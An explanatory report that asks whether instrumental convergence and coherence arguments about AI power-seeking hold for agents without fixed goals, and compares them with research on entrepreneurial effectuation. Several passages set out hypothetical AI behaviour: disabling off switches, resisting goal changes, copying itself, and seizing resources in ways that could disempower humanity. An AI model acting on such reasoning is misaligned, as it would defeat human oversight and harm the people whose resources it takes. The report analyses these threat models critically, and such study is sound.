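# Do coherence and instrumental convergence arguments apply to agents without fixed goals?

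## What it means to have a fixed goal

AI safety researchers use two ideas, instrumental convergence and coherence, to predict how advanced AI agents will behave. An agent is, roughly, a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Together, the two ideas support the well-known prediction that capable AI agents will tend to seek power, quite possibly at people's expense, even if nobody designed them to.

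According to the instrumental convergence argument, power (the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes) helps with almost any goal an agent might have. A capable agent will therefore probably pursue power, even if nobody knows what its goal is.

The coherence argument is that an agent whose choices do not fit one consistent set of preferences will sometimes accept avoidable losses. A sufficiently capable agent will not do that, so it will choose as if it had one consistent set of preferences.

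Researchers usually predict instrumental convergence for agents that already have goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the convergence thesis its standard wording, and his argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents would seek self-preservation starts by supposing that an agent has a final goal reaching some way into the future. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Convergence?*, doubts that all such agents would want power, but still assumes that an imagined superintelligence called Sia has desires, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines a goal as a later state that an agent selects its policy to reach. These are reasonable starting points, but people often work out what they want as they go along, and change their minds later. If an AI agent did the same, would the prediction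 still hold?

### Goals, preferences and utility

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. If someone wants to speak Portuguese for its own sake and saves up for a flight to Lisbon to learn it, saving is an instrumental goal. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom points out that people usually value their own survival for its own sake, whereas a software agent might not, but would still have reason to survive because it can do more for its goal while it is running. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

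An agent can prefer X to Y, prefer Y to X, or be indifferent between them. It can also have what Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap, in which it neither prefers one option nor counts the two as equally good. Thornley's test for telling a gap from indifference is whether slightly improving one option creates a preference. If an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, adding a dollar to either pot should make it prefer that pot. The agent may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may change nothing. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences.

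A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent has to send a parcel, and its utility function gives 1 to delivery today, 0.6 to delivery tomorrow and 0 to losing the parcel. A courier has a 70% chance of delivering today and a 30% chance of losing the parcel, while the post is certain to deliver tomorrow. The expected utility is 0.7 for the courier and 0.6 for the post.

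- Courier: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- Post: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

An expected utility maximiser picks the courier when delivery tomorrow has a utility of 0.6. If that utility rises to 0.8, it picks the post, even though the probabilities have not changed.

As Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so assuming that an agent maximises is an assumption about how it pursues its goals, not what they are. Tarsney still calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". It matters for agents without fixed goals because, at each choice, Tarsney's maximiser compares its options by a ranking that does not depend on which other options are available or what the agent chose before.

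### Three senses of "fixed goal"

A "fixed goal" can mean that one utility function describes all of an agent's choices, that the agent settles its goal before it considers the means, or that its goal stays the same over time. An agent can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others, but writers on AI risk often switch between them without saying so.

**One utility function describes all the choices.** Every agent meets this condition unless the utility function is restricted in some way. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) shows this by constructing a utility function from an agent's policy, the rule that gives its action after every possible history of the world. The function U(h, a) equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and no other policy does as well, so the agent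 maximises U. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches, which is an expected utility maximiser but has no goal in any ordinary sense.

The condition is no longer trivial if the function can rank only certain things, such as final states of the world, and the agent isn't indifferent between all of them. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be restricted in this way. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) also builds on the freedom to choose what the function ranks. An agent can have a utility function over its trajectory, the record of the states it met and the actions it took, so a trading agent could have preferences about how it trades as well as about its profit.

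In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace argues against Shah that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on whether an onlooker can rationalise its behaviour. If the agent's choices clash with those preferences and beliefs, Grace says, it is under pressure to change, even if it looks consistent from outside. That seems right for an agent that has preferences, but it doesn't help with the twitching robot, which on Shah's view is hard to describe as having preferences at all. So we need some further test for having a goal.

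*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on AI risk, proposes a test for whether a system is pursuing a goal, using the example of a laboratory rat. The rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If it is then placed six steps away, and it takes three steps and paws the air, it has learned a routine. If it walks all six steps and presses the lever, it helps to describe the rat as pursuing something, and more so if it also gets round obstacles on the way. The twitching robot fails this test. The essay also distinguishes systems built to maximise a particular function from systems whose behaviour can be described afterwards as maximising some function, which is true of any system.

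**An agent with a fixed goal settles that goal before it considers its means.** Economists mostly take this order for granted. Sarasvathy (2023), in *Questions worth asking for futures worth making*, criticizes economics for treating preferences as given, when entrepreneurs often do not know which goals they want to achieve and form them while acting. Sarasvathy calls this way of working effectuation.

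It is harder than it looks to say what an agent without a fixed goal does differently from an agent with one. Suppose a carpenter has some leftover oak. She may have decided long ago that she prefers making chairs to tables and tables to boxes, and now makes the best of these that the wood allows. Or she may have had no such ranking, and wants to make a rocking horse only after seeing that a curved piece would do for the rocker. Someone who watched her for a single afternoon could not tell which kind of carpenter she was, since an agent maximising a fixed goal also does different things with different materials.

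Varying her tools might reveal the difference. Suppose she prefers making a table to making a box when she has only a saw, but prefers making the box when she also has a lathe, although she needs no lathe for either. Then no single ranking of finished objects fits her choices, and she is not a maximiser of the kind Tarsney describes. But her late-formed goals could happen to fit one ranking, and then one utility function over finished objects would describe all her choices even though she settled none of her goals in advance.

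**The goal stays the same over time.** The influential blog post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (nostalgebraist, 2022) distinguishes this from having consistent preferences. It observes that writers had argued at length over whether an advanced AI's preferences would be consistent, while assuming without saying so that those preferences would not change. The post describes the agent they had in mind as having a "wrapper", an outermost process that directs all the agent's abilities at one goal and that nothing inside the agent can revise. Humans plan and reason across many domains without a wrapper. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change. Bostrom also accepts that people often let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

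The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against calling drift in an agent's goals irrational. It distinguishes choosing suitable means to an end from choosing the end itself. On this view, an agent that gives up a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it has.

With the three senses apart, the mixed cases are easy to find:

- A woman decides at eighteen to become a surgeon, arranges her life around it, and at forty loses interest and takes up boatbuilding. She settled her goal before she looked at the means, but it did not last.
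- The carpenter who found her rocking horse in a piece of scrap may spend the next ten years making rocking horses. Her goal came from her means and has been stable ever since.
- Someone may have cared all their life about family keepsakes and about fine jewellery, and still have a preferential gap between the album and the egg. Their goals are settled and steady, but the gap means that they are not an expected utility maximiser.

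An agent can be effective even if its goals can change. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a hypothetical language model that makes sure its user is on time for a meeting next Thursday when given one prompt, and investigates a scientific question when given another. It plans and gets around obstacles in both tasks, but it need not value any one outcome across the two.

### The agents to compare

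In the rest of this report, a fixed-goal agent is one that settles its final goals before it considers how to achieve them, and keeps those goals while it acts. This definition leaves out the condition about utility functions because the coherence argument is supposed to establish that condition.

A means-driven agent starts with the means it has and picks a goal it can achieve with them. A short-sighted one considers only what it can do now, while a forward-looking one also considers that it will choose other goals later. Suppose someone offers to buy a carpenter's lathe on a day when she has no use for it. If she is short-sighted, she has no reason to keep it. If she is forward-looking, she has a reason to keep it because she knows she will want to make other things, even though she can't yet say what.

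Other agents act on motivations that depend on context. A reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* predicts that real learning systems will have a nearly continuous spread of possible goals, which varies strongly with the situation and evolves as the system meets new situations. Shard theory, an account of how learning shapes motivation, similarly holds that an agent has many learned influences on its decisions, called shards, each triggered by particular contexts.

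Finally, an agent may follow a practice, such as mathematics or friendship. Peli Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) that rational people do not have goals in the relevant sense. On this view, a good action belongs to a practice roughly as a note belongs to a melody, and means and ends are not strictly separate. A mathematician doing good work is not producing a quantity of mathematical value by the most efficient means.

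| Kind of agent | Does one utility function over outcomes describe it? | Does it settle its goals before surveying its means? | Do its goals stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | Often, but not if it has preferential gaps | Yes | Yes, while it acts |
| Means-driven, short-sighted | Not necessarily | No | Until it next chooses |
| Means-driven, forward-looking | Not necessarily | No | Until it next chooses, and it expects to choose again |
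| Driven by context | Not necessarily | Partly: it has learned tendencies, and the situation triggers some of them | Not across situations |
| Following a practice | Grietzer thinks such a description artificial | No: means and ends take shape together | The standards develop with the practice |

Real systems can combine fixed goals and context-dependent motivation. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts over many steps. Typically a user gives it an objective and the model plans how to meet it. Within that task it may behave much like a fixed-goal agent, but context-dependent motivation may better describe its behavior over a month of different users and tasks.

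### How the two arguments join

The convergence argument is that an agent with some goal or other will pursue power. The coherence argument is meant to show that the agent has a goal. According to Thornley, authors usually argue that advanced agents will be representable as expected utility maximisers, then suggest that such agents will appear goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and fight attempts to shut them down. Tarsney mentions coherence as one possible justification for treating AI agents as maximisers, but is sceptical of it.

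The coherence argument does not obviously establish what the convergence argument requires. Even if the coherence argument succeeds completely, it shows only that one utility function describes the agent's choices. The convergence argument also requires the agent to care about how the world turns out, and for long enough that gathering power now will help it later. A utility function that rewards twitching, for example, gives a robot no reason to acquire anything. Shah adds that Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist who made an early and influential case for convergent drives, assumed goals from the start. He defined an AI as a system with goals and argued from there to utility maximisation.

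The inference from having goals to seeking power also has a gap. Bostrom's thesis infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things from the claim that those things would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026) distinguishes these two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad also notes that many arguments for this inference assume that AI agents have goals and optimise them, which may not be obvious.

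AI agents may still have goals. Shah objects to inferring goals from intelligence alone, but he agrees that nobody would set out to build an intelligent machine that only twitches. People build AI systems to get things done. If a company successfully trains an agent to maximise profit over ten years, the agent has a goal whether or not the coherence arguments succeed, and the instrumental convergence argument applies to it directly.

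## The view that capable agents acquire fixed goals and seek power

Many AI safety researchers think developers could accidentally build something like that ten-year profit maximiser. They think a capable agent with almost any goal will clarify that goal, hold on to it, and gather whatever helps achieve it.

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a chess robot. Nobody has given it a wish to live, but it can't play chess while it is off. So, as Omohundro (2016) puts it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off".

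*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) derives several other drives from the robot's goal of winning chess games. The robot would want more processors, money for chess books and tutors, and a more efficient search algorithm, which takes effort to develop only once but helps in every later game. It would also want to redesign itself, make backup copies, and stop anyone from changing its goal to include checkers, since it would then play less chess.

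Bostrom's 2012 list is similar, but he gives more attention to the exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that is still around can do more for its goal | The agent can make exact copies of itself, so no single copy matters much |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self is more likely to work for a goal it still has | Changing a goal would help it win the trust of partners |
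| Better thinking and more information | Better decisions make success more likely | It can rely on expert advice, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more of what it wants from the same inputs | Development costs more than the technology is worth to it |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project | Resources are expensive to gather, or rivals already hold them |

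Bostrom also objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

### Seeking power without wanting it

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky develops this point in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there, not because they especially love buying tickets. Similarly, an agent that selects actions for their consequences will acquire resources whenever that leads to more of what it wants, even if resources aren't part of its goal.

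In symbols, let U be the agent's utility function and π a policy. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

π* = argmax E[U | π]

Let X be the set of policies that involve acquiring resources. Yudkowsky calls X convergent if the best policy, π*, is in X for most goals, and suggests 90% of simply describable utility functions as an arbitrary threshold. Nobody has counted these functions, so the claim that X is convergent rests on a judgement about what the best policies would look like. The agent also acquires resources only when doing so serves its goal. A chess program, for example, usually protects its pawns but sacrifices one when that leads to checkmate.

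Yudkowsky argues that an agent would want all available energy if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. This condition plausibly holds for making paperclips and even for keeping a single button pressed, since a stronger fortress around the button always makes failure slightly less likely. It does not hold for an agent whose goals need only limited effort in a limited place and which also counts side effects against a plan. Yudkowsky thinks engineers would have to build such an agent deliberately.

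Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its stock of resources determines which actions it can take. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value. If people live in such a region, would the agent leave them alone?

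The answer depends on "cheap lunches", the model's term for plans that yield new resources from a region without a lasting loss of resources, using only resources that the agent isn't using elsewhere. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best overall plans, at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If the new resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every best plan takes them.

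Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and spending a unit turns a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region, and the others start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one. If the agent does care about the region, it still turns nearly every 0 there into a 1 or burns it. In either case, anyone who lived there and valued the original pattern would lose it.

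The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the results will seem trivial to people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. They also acknowledge that their agent finds the best plan however hard the search is, and stands outside the universe it acts on. The model also covers only agents with a fixed goal in all three senses, because the agent's utility function is set before the first move and never changes.

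### How long a goal has to last

Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to preserve themselves needs only a goal that reaches some way into the future, possibly not very far. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even this single errand gives the robot an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. But the incentive may be small. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, disabling the switch improves its chances of success by at most one percentage point, and tampering with the switch may itself get the robot into trouble.

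Gathering resources takes time, so it speeds up a job only if the job is long enough. Suppose an agent can spend 20 minutes getting access to a second server, which would double its speed. If its job takes an hour on one server, getting the second cuts the total to 20 + 30 = 50 minutes. If the job takes half an hour, getting the second server increases the total to 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. The break-even point is a 40-minute job. An agent with a day's work would get the server, and an agent with a goal for the next century might reasonably spend years building data centres first.

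An agent's reason to seek power also depends on whether it will still have its goal when the power becomes useful. A woman who wants a forest to be standing in 200 years can leave money to a trust that will protect it after she dies. But if she keeps the money and later becomes a property developer, she may spend it on clearing the forest. So the power must remain committed to the goal until it is used, even if the agent does not. An agent that expects its goal to change has less reason to gather power for its present goal, unless it can prevent the change or give the power to someone more likely to use it for that goal. Philosophers dispute whether the agent would have any reason to prevent the change.

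### Why goals might become fixed

One reason to expect lasting goals is that developers want to train agents to finish long jobs. An agent that spends three weeks moving a company's records to a new system will run into missing files and crashed servers, and it is unlikely to finish if it forgets what it was doing each time. Training that rewards finished jobs therefore favours agents that keep the same aim while they change their methods. This is a good argument for persistence within a job, but it doesn't show that the agent will have one goal across all its jobs.

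Training may also give an agent a lasting goal that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent could also learn to seek power without planning to. Yudkowsky notes that if a system does better after it gets more computing power, training may reinforce whatever behaviour accompanied the gain in computing power.

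Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a different reason, that agents will make their own goals fixed. An agent that can rewrite its software knows that its later versions can too, so if it wants their changes to serve its present goals, it should state those goals clearly. For example, a robot that is supposed to play both chess and checkers has to work out how much each is worth, and a utility function records the answer. This explains why an agent might clarify and reconcile vague or conflicting goals, but not why an agent that makes up its goals as it goes along would want to stop doing so.

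Omohundro also appeals to coherence. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will waste time and energy driving in circles, always returning to where it started. Competition and natural selection act only against weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but a self-improving agent can look for all its weaknesses and remove them in advance. Omohundro concludes that such agents will tend to become expected utility maximisers, though philosophers dispute whether the theorem he relies on proves this.

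Bostrom expects less pressure towards consistency. He points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses money only if somebody offers it the right series of bets. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, may be better off not working to make all its beliefs consistent. The same seems true of preferences. An agent has good reason to fix preferences that keep it driving in circles, but an inconsistency that rarely affects its choices may not be worth fixing.

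### The argument step by step

The whole argument, with the sense of "fixed goal" that each step uses, goes roughly like this:

1. A capable agent compares its possible actions by how well they serve a final goal. (It settles the goal before it considers the means.)
2. If its preferences conflict, it corrects them until one utility function describes all its choices. (One utility function describes the choices.)
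3. Its goal concerns the future, and it keeps the goal until the power it gathers now becomes useful. (The goal stays the same over time.)
4. More power would make success more likely for most final goals. (This compares possible goals, so it doesn't require any agent to have a fixed one.)
5. So most capable agents have a reason to seek power. (This relies on steps 1 and 3.)
6. Many of them will act on that reason, because nothing else they care about outweighs it. (This is easiest to defend if one utility function weighs everything.)
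7. Many will seek so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control. (This adds a claim about how much power they seek, not about how fixed their goals are.)

Step 2 matters less than its prominence in the literature suggests. The coffee robot might have many gaps in its preferences and still disable its off switch. In Omohundro's version, step 2 supports step 3, because an agent that has written down its utility function will try to protect it. According to a commentary published by the IEET, a technology think tank, Bostrom seems to assume final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. Step 3 covers stability, but steps 6 and 7 need something closer to a goal that overrides everything else, and an agent could keep a goal all its life without giving it that priority.

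### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis, which he calls "Goal Realization" (step 4) and "Goal Pursuit" (step 6). Step 7 is a third, much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that many agents are likely to pursue things such as power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find world domination rather unappealing.

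An AI agent might be different if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or if it valued something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some unwanted goals but sees no good argument that these will be so extreme. The known examples mostly involve simple systems, like the key collector. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused for sensible moral reasons.

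That answer is better evidence of what the model understands than of what it would do. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Even if moral beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, he suggests, a strong enough desire for something else might override them. Good moral answers do still count against the picture of an AI that takes every instruction far too literally.

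A stronger reply to Thorstad allows for agents that care about several things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that a little concern for a region isn't enough to protect it. Suppose an agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without a forest's timber and 108 with it, while the difference between the forest's best and worst states is worth only 5 to the agent. Since 108 is more than 100 + 5, every optimal plan takes timber from the forest. If the timber raised the utility elsewhere only to 103, the agent might leave the forest alone.

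So a decent person's refusal to rob a bank doesn't show that an agent with weaker scruples would also refuse, especially when the prize is much larger. But we can't infer from the theorem how strong an AI agent's scruples will be. The theorem also covers taking any resources from a region, which could mean a few trees rather than the whole forest. Thorstad therefore still has reason to doubt the catastrophic claim, though given the reply, it seems riskier to rely on an agent caring about people just a bit.

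### When is power worth pursuing?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, the inference that an agent has a reason to seek power because power is useful. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it would promote one of its goals. The obvious definition of "promote" is to make success more likely, but that definition doesn't specify what the likelihood should be compared with.

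Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and that if he doesn't email the head he will email the dean. Emailing the head guarantees him the job, but he is no more likely to get it than if he doesn't email the head. Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if:

P(goal | A) > P(goal | B)

Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but agents will rarely face that choice. Sharadin suggests that people could prevent it from arising by giving AI agents a basic income. The claim that extreme resources are better than moderate ones is more worrying, but it is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is no better off with a million dollars than with one.

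Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. This view doesn't help the argument, since having an extra dollar doesn't in itself bring the world closer to one where he has the gum. Even for a goal with no natural end, such as calculating digits of pi, he distinguishes having vast resources from pursuing them. He would happily have millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life pursuing them.

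Sharadin is right to ask for a comparison, but Yudkowsky already compares the best plan that acquires resources with the best plan that doesn't. He notes that paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but is a bad plan if someone else sells the ticket for $400. The gum example isn't much of a counterexample, because an agent that wants gum right now has no time to gather resources.

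Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check makes success slightly more certain, so an expected utility maximiser will keep checking as long as doing so has no significant drawback and it has nothing better to do. But an agent that stops when it is sure enough has no reason to continue. For modest goals, then, the argument that an agent would seek unlimited resources depends heavily on the agent being a maximiser, which is what the coherence argument was supposed to show.

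Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them because pursuing them takes effort. Bostrom expects that effort to become very small for an advanced agent without serious rivals, because a single self-replicating space probe could start colonising much of the observable universe. He agrees that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or competes with equals. Tarsney also finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

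## The view that goals can be chosen from the means at hand

Omohundro's chess robot starts with a goal and then looks for things that would help it win. The management scholar Saras Sarasvathy thinks that experienced founders of companies often work the other way round. She calls this effectuation. Perry et al. (2012) quote her definition, which says that effectuation processes "take a set of means as given" and select between the effects those means could produce. In 2001 she contrasted effectuation with causation, in which people choose an effect and then look for ways to cause it.

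Her example is a cook who has to make dinner. If the host chooses a menu, the cook lists the ingredients, shops for them and cooks the meal. But the host might ask the cook to make something from whatever is in the cupboards. The cook then has to imagine several dinners that the ingredients would allow and pick one.

The textbook *Effectual Entrepreneurship, Third Edition* describes a woman who wants to open an Indian restaurant. Under the conventional approach, she would start with market research, pick a location, divide the city's diners into groups, choose the groups likely to bring the best return, and design a restaurant to suit them. An effectual entrepreneur with hardly any money might instead cook lunches for friends who work in nearby offices. In Sarasvathy's 2001 version, the lunches could grow into a restaurant. But the woman might also find that her customers come more for her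 conversation than for her food, and she might end up writing books and giving talks for a living.

### How to choose without a settled goal

An effectual entrepreneur begins with her means, which Sarasvathy lists in *Effectuation* (2024) as who she is, what she knows and whom she knows. Sarasvathy leaves out money because thinking about it draws attention to what is missing. *Accounting for the future*, a paper on the psychology of effectuation, gives the example of Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who began selling ice cream in Vermont because they had few other skills. They paid plumbers and pianists in coupons for free ice cream.

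The entrepreneur then decides how much she can afford to lose. Suppose a baker can lose $3,000 without getting into trouble. Fitting out a shop would cost $15,000, and a market stall would cost $2,000. She guesses that the shop would make an average profit of $5,000 and the stall about $1,000. If she wanted the highest expected profit, she would choose the shop. The affordable-loss rule excludes the shop however profitable she thinks it would be, and allows the stall even if she has no idea what it would earn.

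But the rule doesn't determine whether she should sell bread from the stall or repair bicycles there. Sarasvathy (2024), in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, advises choosing a project that is worth doing however likely it is to succeed. So the baker still needs some idea of what is worth doing.

Next she talks to other people, and anyone who commits something to the venture helps decide what it will become. Each commitment adds to her means and narrows her goal. If a friend with a van joins the baker, she can deliver across town, but the friend may have joined only because he wants to supply schools.

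Surprises can also change the goal. Sarasvathy discusses the programmer Paul Graham, whose first company, Artix, tried to put art galleries online, but the galleries didn't want to be. Graham and his partners noticed that their software needed only a shopping cart to build online shops, so they started a new company, Viaweb, to build them. They were also relying on a prediction, since the press was full of talk about online shopping, and Sarasvathy finds only "a faint flavor of effectuation" in the story.

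Sarasvathy's last principle is that people can often shape the future instead of predicting it. Someone who always carries an umbrella doesn't need a weather forecast. She judges how effectual an action is mainly by how little it relies on prediction, not by whether it starts from means. This makes effectuation an awkward source of evidence about agents without fixed goals, because an entrepreneur who has only ever wanted money could still distrust forecasts, limit her losses and work with whoever turns up.

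### What the founders did

Sarasvathy developed these principles from her doctoral research under the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. She looked for founders who had at least ten years of full-time experience, failures as well as successes, and at least one public company. By Sarasvathy's account, 245 people qualified and 45 agreed to take part. *Accounting for the future* instead describes a random sample from 145 qualified volunteers. The analysis covers 27 founders, whose companies ranged from $200 million to $6.5 billion.

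Each founder worked through a 17-page set of ten decisions about an imaginary company that sold an educational game about entrepreneurship. The decisions included how to market the game, whom to hire and when to leave the business. The founders took two to four hours and thought aloud as they worked, which made it harder to invent neater reasons afterwards. Sarasvathy spoke only to prompt people who had been silent for more than four seconds.

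According to Sarasvathy's *Effectual Reasoning in Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2001), over 63% of the founders (about 17 people) used effectuation more than 75% of the time. Every founder said something negative about market research.

This is good evidence that successful founders can plan a company without much forecasting. It is weaker evidence that they had no goal, because Sarasvathy had given them the goal of building a company around a particular product. They could choose their customers, their partners and the shape of the company, but she didn't ask them whether they would rather do something else.

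In *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, Dew, Read and colleagues (2009) compared 27 expert founders with 37 MBA students on the same kind of task. The experts thought of more possible markets, paid less attention to predictions, and emphasized partnerships more. They were also more concerned with making do with what they had and investing only what they could afford to lose. The students tended to "go by the textbook".

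Dew and colleagues imply that experience caused the difference between the two groups. Baron (2009) calls this reasonable but urges caution in a commentary on the comparison, *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision making*. The groups probably also differed in age, wealth and education, and all the experts had succeeded at least once. A person who already has a few million dollars can afford to lose more, and may care less about where the next company ends up. Researchers would need to follow the same people from their first company to their fifth to find out whether experience changes how they choose.

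A sample of successful founders can't show that effectuation causes success, since failed founders may think the same way. Sarasvathy claims that effectuation makes failures cheaper and successes more innovative, and that people who can afford to fail several times are more likely to succeed eventually. She doesn't claim that it makes a given venture more likely to succeed.

### The dispute over whether founders have goals

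In 2015 the management scholars Richard Arend, Hessam Sarooghi and Andrew Burkemper published a critique of effectuation. They complained that the original study's sample was small and had no comparison group, and that much of the theory repeated older work on experimentation and making do. They also doubted that anyone makes purely means-driven decisions, arguing that new ventures almost always begin with a goal or a vision. They pointed out that even the first line Sarasvathy quoted from a sample transcript was about how successful the imaginary company would be.

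In *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)*, Read, Sarasvathy and two colleagues (2016) reply that the critics attacked a straw man and overlooked 77% of the relevant literature. They also say the critics asked whether effectuation is true when they should have asked how, when and for whom it is useful. But they describe the effectual process as purposeful and driven by "high-level goals", which partners' commitments turn into a workable business. If so, the critics were right that founders have goals, although they may have been wrong to think that effectuation denies it.

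Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2016), in *Effectuation, Not Being Pragmatic or Process Theorizing, Remains Ineffectual*, were not persuaded by the reply. Of the 28 further empirical studies it listed, they found only one that supported the superiority of effectuation. They also argued that experts should need effectuation less than novices do, because expertise should reduce uncertainty and effectuation is supposed to be for uncertain situations.

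Sarasvathy has at least a partial answer to the puzzle. When experts can't tell whether a situation is predictable, they prefer to treat it as unpredictable. One founder explained that wrongly trusting a forecast is expensive, whereas people who wrongly distrust one soon find out. This policy makes sense for someone who doesn't know what will happen, but it would make just as much sense if that person had a fixed goal.

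### Goals that people discover by acting

Simon's own work comes closer to the idea of an agent without fixed goals. *Accounting for the future* quotes his remark that if there is a way to design without forecasts, "we should seize on it". In the same book, *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he argued that designers can also do without final goals. He compared planning a city to painting in oils. A painter puts colour on the canvas with one aim in mind, sees a pattern she hadn't expected, and forms a new aim in response. Simon thought that the "final" goals of a long project are standards for choosing what to leave to the people who take over, and that one such standard is to leave them plenty of options.

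In the 1970s, James March, a theorist of organisations, made a similar argument about individuals. He pointed out that we don't treat children as if they already knew what they wanted. A parent may send a reluctant child to violin lessons partly hoping she will come to want things she doesn't want yet. March suggested that adults should sometimes treat their own goals as hypotheses, act on them playfully before they have good reasons to, and see what they learn.

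A man who takes up sailing and finds that he is cold, bored and frightened every weekend has evidence against such a hypothesis. He has learned that sailing isn't for him, but only because he already cared about something else, such as enjoying his weekends. March's advice therefore seems to work best for people who have at least a vague idea of what they want.

With Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen, March also described organisations that have hardly any shared goals. Their 1972 "garbage can" model was based on universities, where people often disagree about aims, don't fully understand how their own institution works, and drift in and out of meetings. In the model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for decisions arrive more or less independently, and decisions depend largely on which of them arrive at the same time. For example, a meeting about a new building may turn into an argument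 about parking because the people in the room are annoyed about parking.

Cohen, March and Olsen simulated this on a computer with ten choices and twenty problems. Participants must put a certain amount of energy into a choice before they can make it, and more energy when more problems are attached. The group can make a choice by solving the attached problems, by deciding before any problem is attached, or by waiting for the problems to move to another choice. In most versions of the simulation, solving the problems was not the most common way to reach a decision.

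Arend and colleagues suggest connecting effectuation to the garbage-can model, because goals and means can also meet by chance within one person. The model shows how an organisation can get things done without anyone choosing an end for the whole. But the organisation's members still want things, and many of its problems go unsolved. An individual who worked this way would be less capable than the founders Sarasvathy studied, so the model is a poor guide to how a capable agent could act without goals.

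### Does the cook lack a goal or have a vague one?

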